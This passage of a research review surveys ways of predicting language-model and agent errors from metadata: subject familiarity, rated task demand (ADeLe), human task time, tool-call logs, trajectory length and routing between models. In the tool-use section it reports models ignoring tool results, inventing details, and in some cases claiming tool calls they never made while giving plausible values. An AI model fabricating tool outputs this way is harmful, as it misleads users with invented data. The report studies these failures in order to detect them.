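Field probably predicts errors mostly because it is associated with other things, most obviously familiarity. Naser suggests that models invent fewer references in NLP and AI because so much of that research is free on the web, whereas structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals. The references that the databases confirmed are consistent with this. Depending on the model, 77–92% were free to read, compared with about 50–55% of published research in general. Their median citation count was also at least 359 for every model, compared with 50–100 citations for a typical paper in these fields.

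However, Naser didn't measure how much of each field was in the models' training data. The four fields also differ in other ways, perhaps including how well the databases cover their journals. Familiarity is therefore a plausible explanation, but the audit didn't test it.

Error rates also vary within a field, as we would expect if familiarity is what matters. Naser cites an experiment by Linardon and colleagues in which GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depressive disorder but 28–29% on less widely known conditions, such as body dysmorphic disorder. This gap within mental health is about as wide as the one between Naser's best and worst fields. Zhong and colleagues tested whether models could name a paper's authors and found that citation counts predicted errors in all eight disciplines. Someone who can look up how well known a subject is should therefore use that before its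 field.

A direct test of whether field adds anything beyond familiarity would compare papers from different fields with the same number of citations. If the models invented details equally often across fields, the field label would be redundant. Zhong and colleagues found that citation counts mattered less in some disciplines than in others, which suggests that field may still help to interpret them.

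Domain can also be a proxy for difficulty. If a law firm's staff ask a model only the legal questions they can't answer themselves, while its accountants use the same model for routine sums, the model will look less reliable on law than on accounting. A new lawyer who asks about basic contract terms would then get a warning based on much harder questions. The same problem affects any attempt to teach users which topics a model is weak on. Rating how demanding each question is would separate the easy legal questions from the hard ones.

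## Task difficulty

Many of the features covered so far may predict errors partly because they correlate with task difficulty. In records of AI agents, hard tasks take more steps and fail more often, so a link between step count and failure may partly reflect difficulty. With a direct measure of difficulty, one could check whether prompt length or field still predicts errors among equally hard tasks.

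### Three measures of difficulty

One measure of difficulty is the failure rate, the share of models or people that get a question wrong. Exam designers have long used the human version. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) describes a 1981 study in which Drum and colleagues predicted how many people would answer reading-comprehension questions correctly. Surface features of the passages, questions and answer options accounted for about three quarters of the variation. A failure rate depends on who takes the test, so adding stronger models to the group makes the same question look easier. It also has to be estimated for questions that nobody has tried.

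Another measure is human time, which is how long a skilled person needs for the task. A third is rated demand, a score for how much of a particular ability the task requires, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of chemistry.

These measures can give different results. Suppose a question contains ten simple additions, and an answer is marked correct only if all ten sums are right. The question takes a person about ten times as long as a single addition but requires no more skill in arithmetic. A model that gets each sum right 95% of the time, independently of the others, will get all ten right only about 60% of the time. Offering four possible answers gives a model that guesses at random a 25% chance of success, without changing what the question requires.

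Difficulty for people does not always match difficulty for models. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of systems that can do advanced mathematics but may struggle to play Pokémon well.

### How ADeLe rates a question

ADeLe (annotated demand levels) is the most developed attempt to predict a model's errors from ratings of a task's demands. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues published it in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (*Nature*, April 2026).

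The method starts with 18 rubrics, each describing six levels of demand, from 0 (none) to 5+ (very high), with three example questions per level. Eleven rubrics cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning or understanding other people's beliefs, and five cover broad areas of knowledge. The last two are atypicality, which is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in books or online, and volume, which follows the logarithm of the time a competent person needs. A separate rating, unguessability, is the chance that a guess will be wrong, so a question with four options scores 75%.

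ADeLe includes some of the features that difficulty might explain, because its atypicality is close to familiarity and its volume measures human time. Zhou and colleagues say that atypicality, volume and unguessability account for an important part of the models' predictability.

One question can score high on one rubric and zero on another. For example, a puzzle that asks what follows from four statements, such as "all A are B" and "some B are C", may be level 4 for logical reasoning but level 0 for understanding other minds. The levels are meant to be comparable across rubrics. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 1,000 can answer a level 4 question, and the share falls tenfold with each further level.

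Zhou and colleagues based this rule partly on education statistics and left a proper calibration to future work. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) attempts one. It takes success rates from tests given to particular groups of people, has a language model estimate the rate for the whole world's population, and converts that rate *p* into a level:

level = −log_*B*(*p*)

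Here *B* is the base of the scale. If *B* is 10, a tenth as many people can answer a question one level higher. The formula converts a human failure rate into a difficulty level, but the result depends on the language model's estimate of how people outside the tested group would do.

Zhou and colleagues then used GPT-4o to apply the 18 rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which produced 289,944 ratings. Their human raters needed 30 to 60 minutes to apply one rubric to 50 questions, so rating everything by hand would have taken roughly 2,900 to 5,800 hours.

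Five of the authors rated a sample of questions to check GPT-4o's ratings, and settled their larger disagreements through discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where values above 0.7 count as good. People who had not worked on the project might agree with GPT-4o less.

### Ability profiles

Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 models on all the questions and gave each model an ability score on each of the 18 scales. To score a model's knowledge of natural science, for example, they kept only the questions where no other demand was higher than the demand for that knowledge. They fit a curve to the model's success rate at each level of that demand, and the ability score is essentially the level at which the model succeeds half the time.

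Llama-3.1-405B had an ability score of 4.3 on natural science, based on 3,785 questions, of which it answered 62% correctly. If the set contained 500 copies of each level-5 question, its accuracy would fall below 40%, but its ability score would still be 4.3. Ability scores therefore have an advantage over error rates by field, which change with the mix of easy and hard questions.

The profiles can also explain results that look inconsistent. A 14-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek got 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard, a set of olympiad problems. Both test mathematical reasoning, but the olympiad problems demand far more of it. The same model got 61.8% on OlymMATH's easier set and 59.1% on GPQA, a science test that demands less reasoning but more specialist knowledge. A single difficulty rating would not show how the demands of these two tests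 differ.

### Predicting success from the ratings

To make the predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest for each model. A random forest combines many decision trees, each of which splits the questions by their ratings. The forest takes the 18 demand ratings and the unguessability rating and outputs the probability that the model will answer correctly. It doesn't use the ability profile, because it learns the model's strengths directly from the model's past successes and failures.

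The main comparison was with a version of Llama-3.1-8B that the researchers fine-tuned to predict success from the question's text. They tested both predictors on new questions from familiar tasks, on tasks left out of training, and on whole benchmarks left out of training. The table, taken from the paper's 2025 preprint, gives averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

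| Test questions | AUROC, demand ratings | AUROC, fine-tuned Llama | Calibration error, demand ratings | Calibration error, fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.011 | 0.043 |
| New tasks | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.022 | 0.075 |
| New benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.037 | 0.121 |

On familiar tasks, a random forest using demand ratings ranks questions as well as a fine-tuned Llama does, so the ratings contain no more useful information for ranking than a small language model can extract from the text. The random forest is better calibrated and does better on unfamiliar questions. On new benchmarks, its predicted chance of success is off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned Llama. Once the ratings exist, training the random forest takes about 4 seconds on a laptop chip, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for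 Llama.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, says that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. That figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.882 on familiar tasks. AUROC is a different measure from accuracy, which is the share of predictions that are right. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so predicting success every time would be 71% accurate but have an AUROC of only 0.5.

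Some of the 0.88 also comes from telling benchmarks apart. GPT-4o got 98.9% right on a test of date arithmetic and 27.2% on a chemistry benchmark. On an equal mix of those two, a predictor that knew only which benchmark a question came from would also have an AUROC of about 0.88. These are two of the most different benchmarks in the set, so this example doesn't show that the ratings add nothing, and the ratings did better than two simpler schemes, one based on domains and the other on levels of learning. But the pooled figure is weak evidence of how well the ratings would rank questions within one kind of work.

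Newer kinds of model may also be harder to predict. On new benchmarks, the AUROC was 0.826 for GPT-4o but 0.710 for OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons before answering. Zhou and colleagues attribute part of this to a shortage of very hard questions, because the best models still often succeeded at level 5. All 15 models date from early 2025 or earlier. Today's models are much stronger, so the scales probably need higher levels to predict their errors well.

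The questions were also better defined than most that people ask. Zhou and colleagues chose tasks with short answers that a program could check and dropped more than a quarter of the initial questions, mostly because of doubts about their quality or because two AI graders disagreed about the answer. A company's staff will ask many vague questions, and ADeLe's results don't show how well the ratings would work on those.

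### Whether rated difficulty is metadata

ADeLe doesn't use metadata in the strict sense, because someone or something has to read a question to rate its demands. The same is true of a question's domain and other labels derived from the query. Demand ratings, like these other labels, are available before the model runs, and a fluent but wrong answer can't influence them.

The objection still matters in practice because a company that keeps token counts but not prompts can't rate its old questions. Rating also costs money. GPT-4o applied each of the 18 rubrics in a separate call and could write up to 1,000 tokens of reasoning per call, or up to 18,000 tokens per question. If a router rated every query this way, rating could easily cost more than answering.

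Fewer ratings, or ratings from a smaller model, might be enough to predict success. The preprint reports that the six most important ratings predict success almost as well as the full set. Zhou and colleagues also tried the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B as the rater. Its agreement with the human ratings was lower, at 0.74, and its ratings predicted success moderately less well.

A rater that misses the trick in a question will probably rate the question as easy, and a similar model may then fall for the trick when it answers. If the rater reads only the question, the answer's wording can't influence the prediction, but the rater and the model can still miss the same things.

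### From ranking to accepted answers

PredictaBoard, the benchmark for assessors, uses an accuracy-rejection curve to find how many answers a company can accept at a given error tolerance, which AUROC doesn't show. The curve shows the model's accuracy on the remaining questions as the assessor rejects more of the questions it scores as riskiest.

In 2025, Pacchiardi and colleagues published baseline results for 492 pairs, matching each of 41 language models with 12 simple assessors. The assessors used numerical representations of the question's text but no demand ratings. The researchers trained them on one part of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, and scored them on another.

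Most assessors did about as well as guessing, and only a few reached an AUROC near 0.7. The best pairs could accept a good share of questions at a 20% error tolerance, which isn't surprising because the most accurate model got 75% right on its own. The share fell sharply at 10% and was close to zero for every assessor below 5%. The best pair at one tolerance wasn't always the best at another. Results were worse on BIG-Bench Hard, a different set of reasoning tasks.

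A calculation shows why the share of answers a company could accept falls so fast. The table gives that share for a model that gets 75% of questions right, assuming the risk scores for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of the same width.

| Error tolerance | AUROC 0.70 | AUROC 0.84 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | 92% |
| 10% | 24% | 65% |
| 5% | 3% | 39% |

The gap between 0.70 and 0.84 matters much more to a company with a strict tolerance. ADeLe averaged 0.84 on familiar tasks, but demand ratings probably aren't the main reason this is higher than PredictaBoard's best results. Zhou and colleagues also tested a simple text-based predictor, much like PredictaBoard's, and it averaged 0.805 on ADeLe's questions. The models and tests also differed. ADeLe mixed 20 benchmarks, which makes ranking easier, while PredictaBoard's main test used one.

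### Human time and the time horizon

The time a person needs for a task is a simpler measure of difficulty than a set of 18 ratings, and a company may already have estimates of it on work tickets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses human time to measure how capable AI agents are. It times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and runs an agent on the same tasks. It then fits a curve for the agent's chance of success against the logarithm of the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

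Like an ADeLe ability score, the horizon marks the difficulty at which the agent fails half the time, but its only scale is time. If an agent has a horizon of four hours and its odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles, it will succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. A company that wanted 95% reliability would have to keep to tasks of about 13 minutes or less.

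The curve describes averages, and tasks of the same length can differ in other ways. An hour spent copying figures between spreadsheets and an hour spent finding a subtle bug count as equally difficult on this scale.

### Success in everyday use

Anthropic's Economic Index reports study how people use its model Claude. They cover a far wider range of work than METR's tests, but nobody times people doing the same tasks, so Claude estimates how long a person would need.

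The January 2026 report found that success fell as this estimate rose. On the API, which developers use to build Claude into their own software, the success rate was about 60% for tasks under an hour and about 45% for tasks of five hours or more. The fitted line crossed 50% at about 3.5 hours. In the Claude.ai chat app, success fell much more slowly, and extending the line put the 50% point at about 19 hours.

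Even the API difference predicts individual errors poorly. If half of a company's tasks would take a person under an hour and half would take five hours or more, with those success rates, human time would predict errors with an AUROC of about 0.58.

Chat users can correct Claude as they go, which probably explains part of the gap between chat and the API. In Anthropic's later report on daily rhythms and outputs, the median chat that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session that produces one in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a single human prompt. A long chat may be a series of short tasks, each of which the user checks before going on.

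The two kinds of traffic also differ in how tasks are selected and counted. People choose which tasks to bring to a chat and may avoid ones they expect to fail. In the API data, Claude Code splits a coding job into smaller calls. Anthropic (2026) reports in *Learning curves* that its system labels these calls as separate tasks, so the time estimate for one call may cover only a fragment of the job. The 3.5 and 19 hours therefore shouldn't be read as one model's limits under two sets of conditions.

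Claude also judged whether each conversation had succeeded, which limits what we can conclude from all of these figures. Claude can see that a user thanked it or that a program ran, but it usually can't see whether the user later found a mistake. Convincing wrong answers may therefore count as successes, and these are the errors it is most important for a predictor to find.

The effect on the trend is harder to guess. If mistakes in long tasks are harder to notice, Claude will miss more of them, and the true success rate falls faster with task length than the reported rate. If Claude instead marks long tasks as failures because they look unfinished, the true rate falls more slowly than the reported one. Claude's time estimates could add to either problem, since a model that misunderstands a task may misjudge both its length and its outcome. Independently checking the outcomes of a random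 sample of conversations would help settle this.

### Experienced users

Account age is metadata in the strict sense, because a company can look it up without reading any conversations. Anthropic found that conversations in February 2026 were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed if the user had signed up at least six months earlier.

That gap could exist because experienced users bring different tasks. When Anthropic compared conversations within the same narrow category of task, such as valuing a company, the gap shrank to about 3 points. It was about 4 points when Anthropic also controlled for the model, the type of use and the country.

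The drop from 5 points to 3 suggests that experienced users' mix of tasks is, if anything, easier for Claude. This is slightly surprising, because experienced users seem to bring more advanced work. Each extra year since signing up goes with almost one more year of schooling needed to understand the user's prompts. The schooling a prompt requires is therefore a poor guide to whether Claude will succeed.

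Anthropic suggests that people may learn to use Claude better with practice, but the data also fit other explanations. Early adopters may have been more skilled from the start, and people who got poor results may have left before February. Experienced users may also state their goals more clearly, which would make it easier for Claude to recognise a success.

The size of the gap matters more than its cause for predicting errors, and the gap is small. If half of all conversations came from experienced users, and 70% of their conversations succeeded compared with 65% of everyone else's, account age would have an AUROC of about 0.53. A company that checked only the newer users' conversations would review half of the total and find 54% of the failures.

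## Tool use and the record of the work

An agent's trajectory is the recorded sequence of its steps, tool calls and tool responses. It can differ between two attempts at the same task, unlike the task's difficulty.

Someone with an agent's trajectory can check, without opening the final answer, whether the agent called the tool it needed, how many steps and retries it took, which errors came back and whether any tests ran. Many coding agents do everything through a command line, though, so a program has to examine the text of each command to tell a test from a file edit. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, wrote such a program and applied it to 143,209 coding runs. On a sample of 500 actions, it matched the consensus of six AI models 82.4% of the time on the type of action and 68.8% on whether an edit created, changed or deleted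 a file. Error predictions based on counts of edits and tests therefore start from somewhat inaccurate data.

### Calling a tool and using its result

A model can call the right tool, receive the right value and still write a different one in its answer. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested for this with 1,000 questions in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. For 750 of them, the model needed a tool, which returned a made-up value, such as a share price, that contradicted what a model would probably remember. The other 250 were controls that needed no tool. The rates in the table are averages over 19 models.

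| Failure | What the model does | Where it shows | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool skip | makes no valid call to a tool it needs | call log | 19.3% of tool questions |
| Ignored result | calls the tool but doesn't use what came back | answer | 4.8% of tool questions |
| Fabricated output | calls the tool but adds invented details | answer | 0.9% of tool questions |
| Unnecessary use | calls a tool when it needs none | call log | 9.5% of control questions |

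(Almost all of the unnecessary calls came from two Llama 3.1 models. None of the other 17 made them on more than 1.6% of control questions.)

Skipped tool calls account for 77% of the failures on tool questions. The call log shows whether the model made a call, but not whether the question needed one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no call on about 117 tool questions, which all count as failures, and none on the 250 control questions, which it answered correctly. Failures therefore make up 32% of the answers without a call and 6% of the answers with one, and predicting failure from the presence of a call alone would give an AUROC of 0.73. Adding a label, derived from the query, for whether the question needs a tool would raise that to 0.88.

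The benchmark makes this look easier than it usually is. Soni counts every skipped tool call as a failure, and the correct values contradict the model's memory, so a model could hardly guess them without the tool. With an ordinary tool, the remembered value would often be right.

The call log can sometimes reveal what a reader of the answer would miss. Two small models, which Soni left out of the main comparison, never made a valid tool call on the tool questions. In several cases they still cited a tool by name and gave plausible values. (For one of them, the software that reads its calls may have been partly at fault.)

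A logged tool call is better evidence of proper tool use for some models than for others. After calling a tool it needed, Grok-4.3 ignored the result or invented details about 2% of the time, compared with about 40% for Llama-3.1-8B. Finding these failures requires checking the answer, and a simple text search isn't quite enough. Soni's rule-based check, which searched the answer for the value the tool returned, put the average rate of clean tool use at 71%. Combining it with two AI judges, which could recognise paraphrases, raised the figure to 75%.

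### Tool errors

In *The Tool Decathlon*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested models across 32 applications on 108 tasks, such as grading homework that students had emailed. They analyzed tool errors in two ways and got different results.

Across models, they found no significant correlation between the rate of tool-call errors and the success rate. They suggest that an error message may even help by showing the model how a tool works. With only 17 models in the main results, the study could have missed a moderate correlation, but a company shouldn't choose between models by counting their errors.

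Most models succeeded less often in runs with a tool error, and the gap was largest for GPT-5. This is some reason to check one model's runs with tool errors before its runs without them. It doesn't show that the errors caused the failures, because the comparison mixes tasks, and harder tasks probably produce more of both. The models also date from 2025, and the best completed only 38.6% of the tasks.

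A run without errors can still end in a wrong answer. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (Necula, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 on writing programs to answer 30 questions from Eurostat data, such as the gap between female and male unemployment. When the model had only the question and the name of the dataset, 71 of 90 programs ran, and 46 of those 71 gave a wrong answer. A program can run without errors even if it picks the total population instead of the labour force.

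Necula then gave the model a description of the dataset's codes and up to three attempts, with a report of what had gone wrong after each failed attempt. After the retries, all 90 final programs ran without an error. Of these, 69 gave the right answer and 21 gave a wrong one.

The number of right answers was also 69 when the model got the same number of attempts but no error reports. Across both set-ups, 69% of the answers that took a retry were right, compared with 79% of the rest. Whether an answer took a retry predicts errors with an AUROC of only 0.54.

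Coding agents leave more evidence of failure. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40 of 47 failed runs by a bug-fixing agent contained an explicit sign of trouble, such as a crash or a failing test, after the agent's first edit. Many successful runs probably contain such signs too, since agents often run tests before finishing a fix.

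### Longer runs and failure

Step counts are probably the most widely studied feature of agent trajectories. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) compared successful and failed runs by three coding agents on the Lite and Verified versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. Failed runs were longer on average in all six comparisons, by 12.6% to 82.5%. The gap was largest for OpenHands on Verified, where successful runs averaged 54 steps and failed runs averaged 99.

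The same pattern appears in a newer paper, *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026), in which Qwen3.8-Max worked on scientific software tasks at a command line. Its successful runs lasted a median of 58 turns, while the failures attributed to the model lasted a median of 85.

A step count means little without knowing which agent produced it. On SWE-bench Verified, SWE-agent's successful runs averaged 152 steps, far more than OpenHands' failed ones. Agents also do different amounts of work per step. In *DeployBench* (2026), where agents set up software from research projects, Grok-4.20 averaged 10.4 commands per task, which together contained 115.3 separate operations.

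The rules for ending a run also affect how its length relates to failure. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) found that failed runs were longer than successful ones on three of its four sets of tasks. The exception was a set that ends a round as soon as the agent does anything other than call a tool, which cuts failing runs short.

### Holding the task fixed

Majgaonkar and colleagues did not control for task difficulty, so the failed runs in their study may have been longer because more of them were on hard tasks.

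Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, were able to check this because they had runs by 19 agents on the same 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They made two comparisons:

- **Same agent, different tasks.** For each agent, they compared its failed runs with its successful ones. Failed runs were longer for all 19 agents, by 14% to 112%.
- **Same task, different agents.** For each of the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, they compared the runs that failed with the runs that succeeded. Successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed ones 39.6. The successful runs were longer on 263 of the tasks, or 63%.

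Both results can be true at once, as in this invented example. Several agents make 100 attempts at an easy task and 100 at a hard one.

| Task | Successful runs | Average steps | Failed runs | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80 | 30 | 20 | 25 |
| Hard | 20 | 70 | 80 | 60 |
| Both | 100 | 38 | 100 | 53 |

On each task, failed runs are shorter than successful ones. In the combined data, failed runs are 39% longer because 80 of the 100 failures come from the hard task, where every kind of run takes more steps.

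The real data fit this explanation: all 19 agents took more steps on tasks that fewer agents solved. *InteractiveWorld* (2026) also supports the link between long tasks and failure. It measured each task's length by a reference solution instead of the agent's own steps, since a failing model may repeat itself until it reaches the step limit. In all six families of tasks, success tended to fall as the reference solution got longer.

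However, Mehtiyev and Assunção acknowledge that the same-task comparison is also confounded, because it compares different agents and the better ones may do more work before they stop. Their result therefore doesn't show that the same agent does better on the same task when it takes more steps. Testing that would require several runs by each agent on each task, and they had only one.

### What successful agents do

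Two runs of nearly the same length can involve very different work. On one SWE-bench task that needed a one-line fix, an agent using Claude 4 Sonnet took 37 steps and one using GPT-4 took 36. The first agent solved the task by reading the code, reproducing the bug, making one edit and checking it. The second edited the code repeatedly, produced 28 syntax errors and never ran the project's tests.

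Mehtiyev and Assunção found that such habits separate good agents from bad ones more consistently than length does. Agents that made their first edit later solved more tasks (rank correlation 0.68), and agents that spent more of their first ten steps editing solved fewer (−0.78). Agents that spent a larger share of their steps on validation, such as running tests, also solved more (0.50).

Task difficulty is unlikely to explain these correlations. All the agents attempted essentially the same tasks, and the six agents the researchers examined more closely behaved similarly on small and large fixes. For example, Claude 3 Opus started editing immediately whatever the size of the fix.

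The underlying model's ability is a more plausible explanation. Newer models may read more code before editing and also write better fixes, without the first causing the second. There are also only 19 agents, and many share a model or framework. One of the best, Trae with a Doubao model, solved 78% of the tasks with almost no validation steps.

Another drawback of using these habits to predict errors is that they hardly vary within a single agent, which matters to someone who uses only one. Badertdinov and Golubev summarised each agent's habits in eight numbers and used them to identify the agent among 111 candidates on a different set of code repositories. They succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 0.9% by chance, though the agents' mix of tasks may have helped. They also compared 60 pairs of agents whose success rates were within one percentage point of each other, and every pair differed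 on at least two of six measures of how the agents worked. An agent's habits therefore seem to identify it much better than they indicate its success rate.

Mehtiyev and Assunção suggest monitoring the first ten steps and flagging runs that start editing too early. That could work, but a correlation across agents doesn't show that one agent's early-editing runs fail more often than its other runs. Something similar may hold for individual runs, since failed runs in *DeployBench* spent less time inspecting the environment and more time repeating installations and builds. However, this comparison doesn't hold the task fixed either.

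A fix can also be wrong even when the log shows that the agent tested it. Mehtiyev and Assunção examined 12 tasks that needed only a small fix but that no agent solved. The best agents found the right file every time, and their fixes passed the tests the agents ran. But in ten cases the fix was in the wrong part of the program's design. For example, one bug doubled an image's resolution each time a program saved and reloaded it. The agent tried to change how the image appeared on screen, but the fault was in what the program saved.

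### Same model, same task

The cleanest comparison is between runs by the same model on the same task. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) compares such runs using Tool Decathlon data from 22 models, which attempted each task three times. In 515 of 2,286 model-task pairs, the model succeeded at least once and failed at least once.

For each task, Lee listed the tools that more than half of the successful runs had used, leaving out runs by models from the same family as the one being tested. Each run then got a score for how closely its own tools matched the list:

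overlap = tools on both lists / tools on either list

If the usual tools are A, B and C, and a run used A, B and D, the overlap is 2/4, or 0.5. Overlap was on average 0.06 higher in successful runs than in failed runs by the same model on the same task, and 0.05 higher after Lee controlled for run length. Lee estimates that a 0.06 increase in overlap goes with a 5-percentage-point higher chance of success.

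This feature needs only the names of the tools, so it counts as context metadata, and it varies between attempts. But it's weak, because the successful runs matched the list better than the failed ones in only about 60% of the combinations. The difference also isn't clear until the second half of a run. And the method needs a collection of successful runs on the same task, which a company won't have for a new request.

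Lee argues that drifting away from the usual tools causes failure. In one run, GLM-4.6 completed a task in six steps. In another run of the same task, it made the same first five choices, then fetched a web page in the wrong format and made 32 more calls to unusual tools without ever writing the file it needed. The drift could well have caused that failure. But an agent that has misunderstood its task will probably both choose odd tools and fail, so the data don't settle whether drift causes failure, as Lee partly concedes.

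Agents called the same failed tool again after about 47% of errors, whether or not the run went on to succeed, so retries did not help predict success.

### Predicting without explaining

A step count can predict failure even if extra steps don't cause it. Suppose that, in the invented example, every run on the hard task takes more than 50 steps and every run on the easy task takes fewer. A company that reviews only the runs over 50 steps will review half of all runs and find 80 of the 100 failures. That rule has an AUROC of 0.80 only because it identifies the hard task.

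Predicting from metadata can work in practice because outcomes depend so much on the task. Shen and colleagues ran one agent eight times on each of 150 tasks. The agent succeeded all eight times on 77 of them and failed all eight times on 28, so for 70% of the tasks, knowing the task was enough to know the outcome.

Within a single agent, step counts have moderate predictive power. Mehtiyev and Assunção report an effect size for each of 19 agents, which converts directly into an AUROC. The AUROC ranges from 0.59 to 0.78 and is 0.72 for the agent with the highest success rate. These figures use the length of the finished run, so they apply to deciding which results to check rather than when to stop a run.

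Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, tested using step counts to stop runs early. They set a step limit that would stop about 5% of the runs that would otherwise have succeeded. With Qwen3.6-27B as the agent, the limit saved 11.4% of the tokens. A trained monitor that read the task and the agent's recent steps saved 20.4% at the same false alarm rate. The step limit achieved more than half of the monitor's saving without using the run's content.

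Saving tokens does not necessarily increase the share of tasks solved. When Wang and colleagues let the monitor stop more runs and restarted the stopped runs from scratch, that share barely changed, from 66.6% to 66.8%. It rose to 71.8% when the new run could also see the edits from the stopped one.

A confounded signal is the wrong basis for decisions about a single task. In the invented example, someone choosing between two attempts at the hard task should, if anything, prefer the longer one. Stopping every run at 50 steps would turn all 20 successes on the hard task into failures. If the company already knows which task is hard, it learns nothing new from the 50-step rule.

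The signal can also fail when something other than difficulty changes the number of steps. Badertdinov and Golubev found that Claude Opus 4.8 took an average of 31 steps per task at its lowest reasoning effort and 54 at the highest tested. A rule tuned at the lowest effort to flag runs longer than 50 steps would flag many ordinary runs at the highest.

An agent that reaches its step limit may or may not have settled on an answer. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), agents had up to 24 steps to answer each chemistry question using a simulator. In more than 60% of their failures, the strongest agents, Claude Opus and Sonnet, reached the limit after settling on an answer. Gemini Flash 3, a weaker agent, reached it without giving any answer on 117 of 200 questions. The GPT agents, which performed better than Gemini but worse than Claude, mostly failed by answering too soon, after a median of 7 to 9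 steps, so a rule that flagged long runs would have missed most of their errors.

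## Routing queries between models

A company with access to several AI models can save money by using a router, which sends easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) contrasts routers with cascades, in which a small model answers first and a larger one takes over only if that answer looks poor. A router chooses before any model has answered, so it has to predict which models would get the question right.

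Routing research is a large-scale test of predicting errors before any answer exists. Researchers have many models answer the same questions, grade every answer and calculate how well different routers would have chosen between the models. One such collection contains 2.8 million graded answers. Routers usually take the whole question as input, which gives them at least as much information as a label derived from it, such as its domain. If routers can't predict which model will fail, a method that uses only the domain label probably can't either.

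Routing compares several models on one question, whereas deciding which outputs to trust usually means comparing one model's answers to many questions. A good predictor of one model's errors can therefore be useless for routing.

### How a router chooses

Let *Y*(*i*, *m*) be 1 if model *m* answers question *i* correctly and 0 if it doesn't. A router picks a model *r*(*i*) for each of *N* questions, and its accuracy is

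accuracy = (1/*N*) Σ *Y*(*i*, *r*(*i*))

Most routers estimate each model's chance of a right answer and pick the model with the highest estimate, sometimes after subtracting a penalty for its price. The nearest-neighbour router, of which Moslem and Kelleher credit an early version to Shnitzer and colleagues, gets its estimates from similar past questions:

1. Have every model answer a collection of past questions, and mark the answers.
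2. Use an encoder (usually a small language model) to turn each question into a list of numbers, so that similar questions get similar lists.
3. When a new question arrives, encode it and find the most similar past questions, say ten of them.
4. For each model, count how many of the ten it got right.
5. Send the new question to the model with the highest count.

If model A got eight of the ten queries right, model B six and model C three, the router picks A. The same count also predicts error, putting A's chance of being wrong at 20%.

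Learned routers use a trained predictor instead of the lookup. A typical one is a small neural network that takes the encoded question and outputs each model's probability of success. Others learn to rank pairs of models, or estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty.

Researchers compare all of these with an oracle router, which picks a model that answers correctly whenever there is one:

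oracle accuracy = (1/*N*) Σ max *Y*(*i*, *m*), taking the maximum over all models *m*

Suppose model A gets 70 of 100 questions right and model B gets 15 of the other 30 right. An oracle router, which picks a right answer whenever either model gives one, would score 85%. No real router can do this, because it would require knowing which answers are right before choosing. The oracle gap is the difference in accuracy between the oracle and a real router.

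### The plateau

In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks, using the same questions and models for every method within a benchmark. They ran the methods with up to six encoders and averaged the results.

| Benchmark | Models to choose from | Nearest neighbour | Best method | Spread of the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouterBench | 11 | 80.39% | 80.39% | 0.04 points |
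| Nine-by-30k | 9 | 68.36% | 68.38% | 0.07 points |
| EmbedLLM | 112 | 67.16% | 67.51% | 0.52 points |
| R2-Bench | 10 | 82.08% | 82.12% | 0.23 points |
| CARROT/SPROUT | 13 | 86.78% | 86.85% | 0.21 points |

The top five methods were within about 0.2 points of one another on average, and none of the differences that Lu and colleagues could test was statistically significant. Nearest neighbour, whose only training is storing marked answers, was at or near the top on every benchmark. The best combinations of method and encoder were still 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle.

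Lu and colleagues built a second version of Nine-by-30k with 302,371 training questions instead of 23,027, switched to an encoder about three times as large, and fine-tuned the encoder along with the router. Together, these changes raised the average accuracy of eight learned routers by only 1.24 points, from 68.1% to 69.4%, still 13.3 points below the oracle. Nearest neighbour also reached 69.4% with the extra data and the larger encoder, without any fine-tuning.

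### Strong models overall

Lu and colleagues think routers mostly learn which models are strong overall, and little about which model suits a particular question. On the hard questions in Nine-by-30k, which at most three of the nine models got right, the right answers came from a fairly even mix of models. The routers still picked the strongest model far more often than the others, and chose among models in nearly the same proportions as on all questions.

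These hard questions were only 14% of the total but accounted for 65% of the oracle gap. The nearest-neighbour router picked a successful model on only 34% of them, though this was better than chance. Choosing among the nine models at random would succeed 11% of the time on a question that only one model got right and 33% of the time on a question that three got right.

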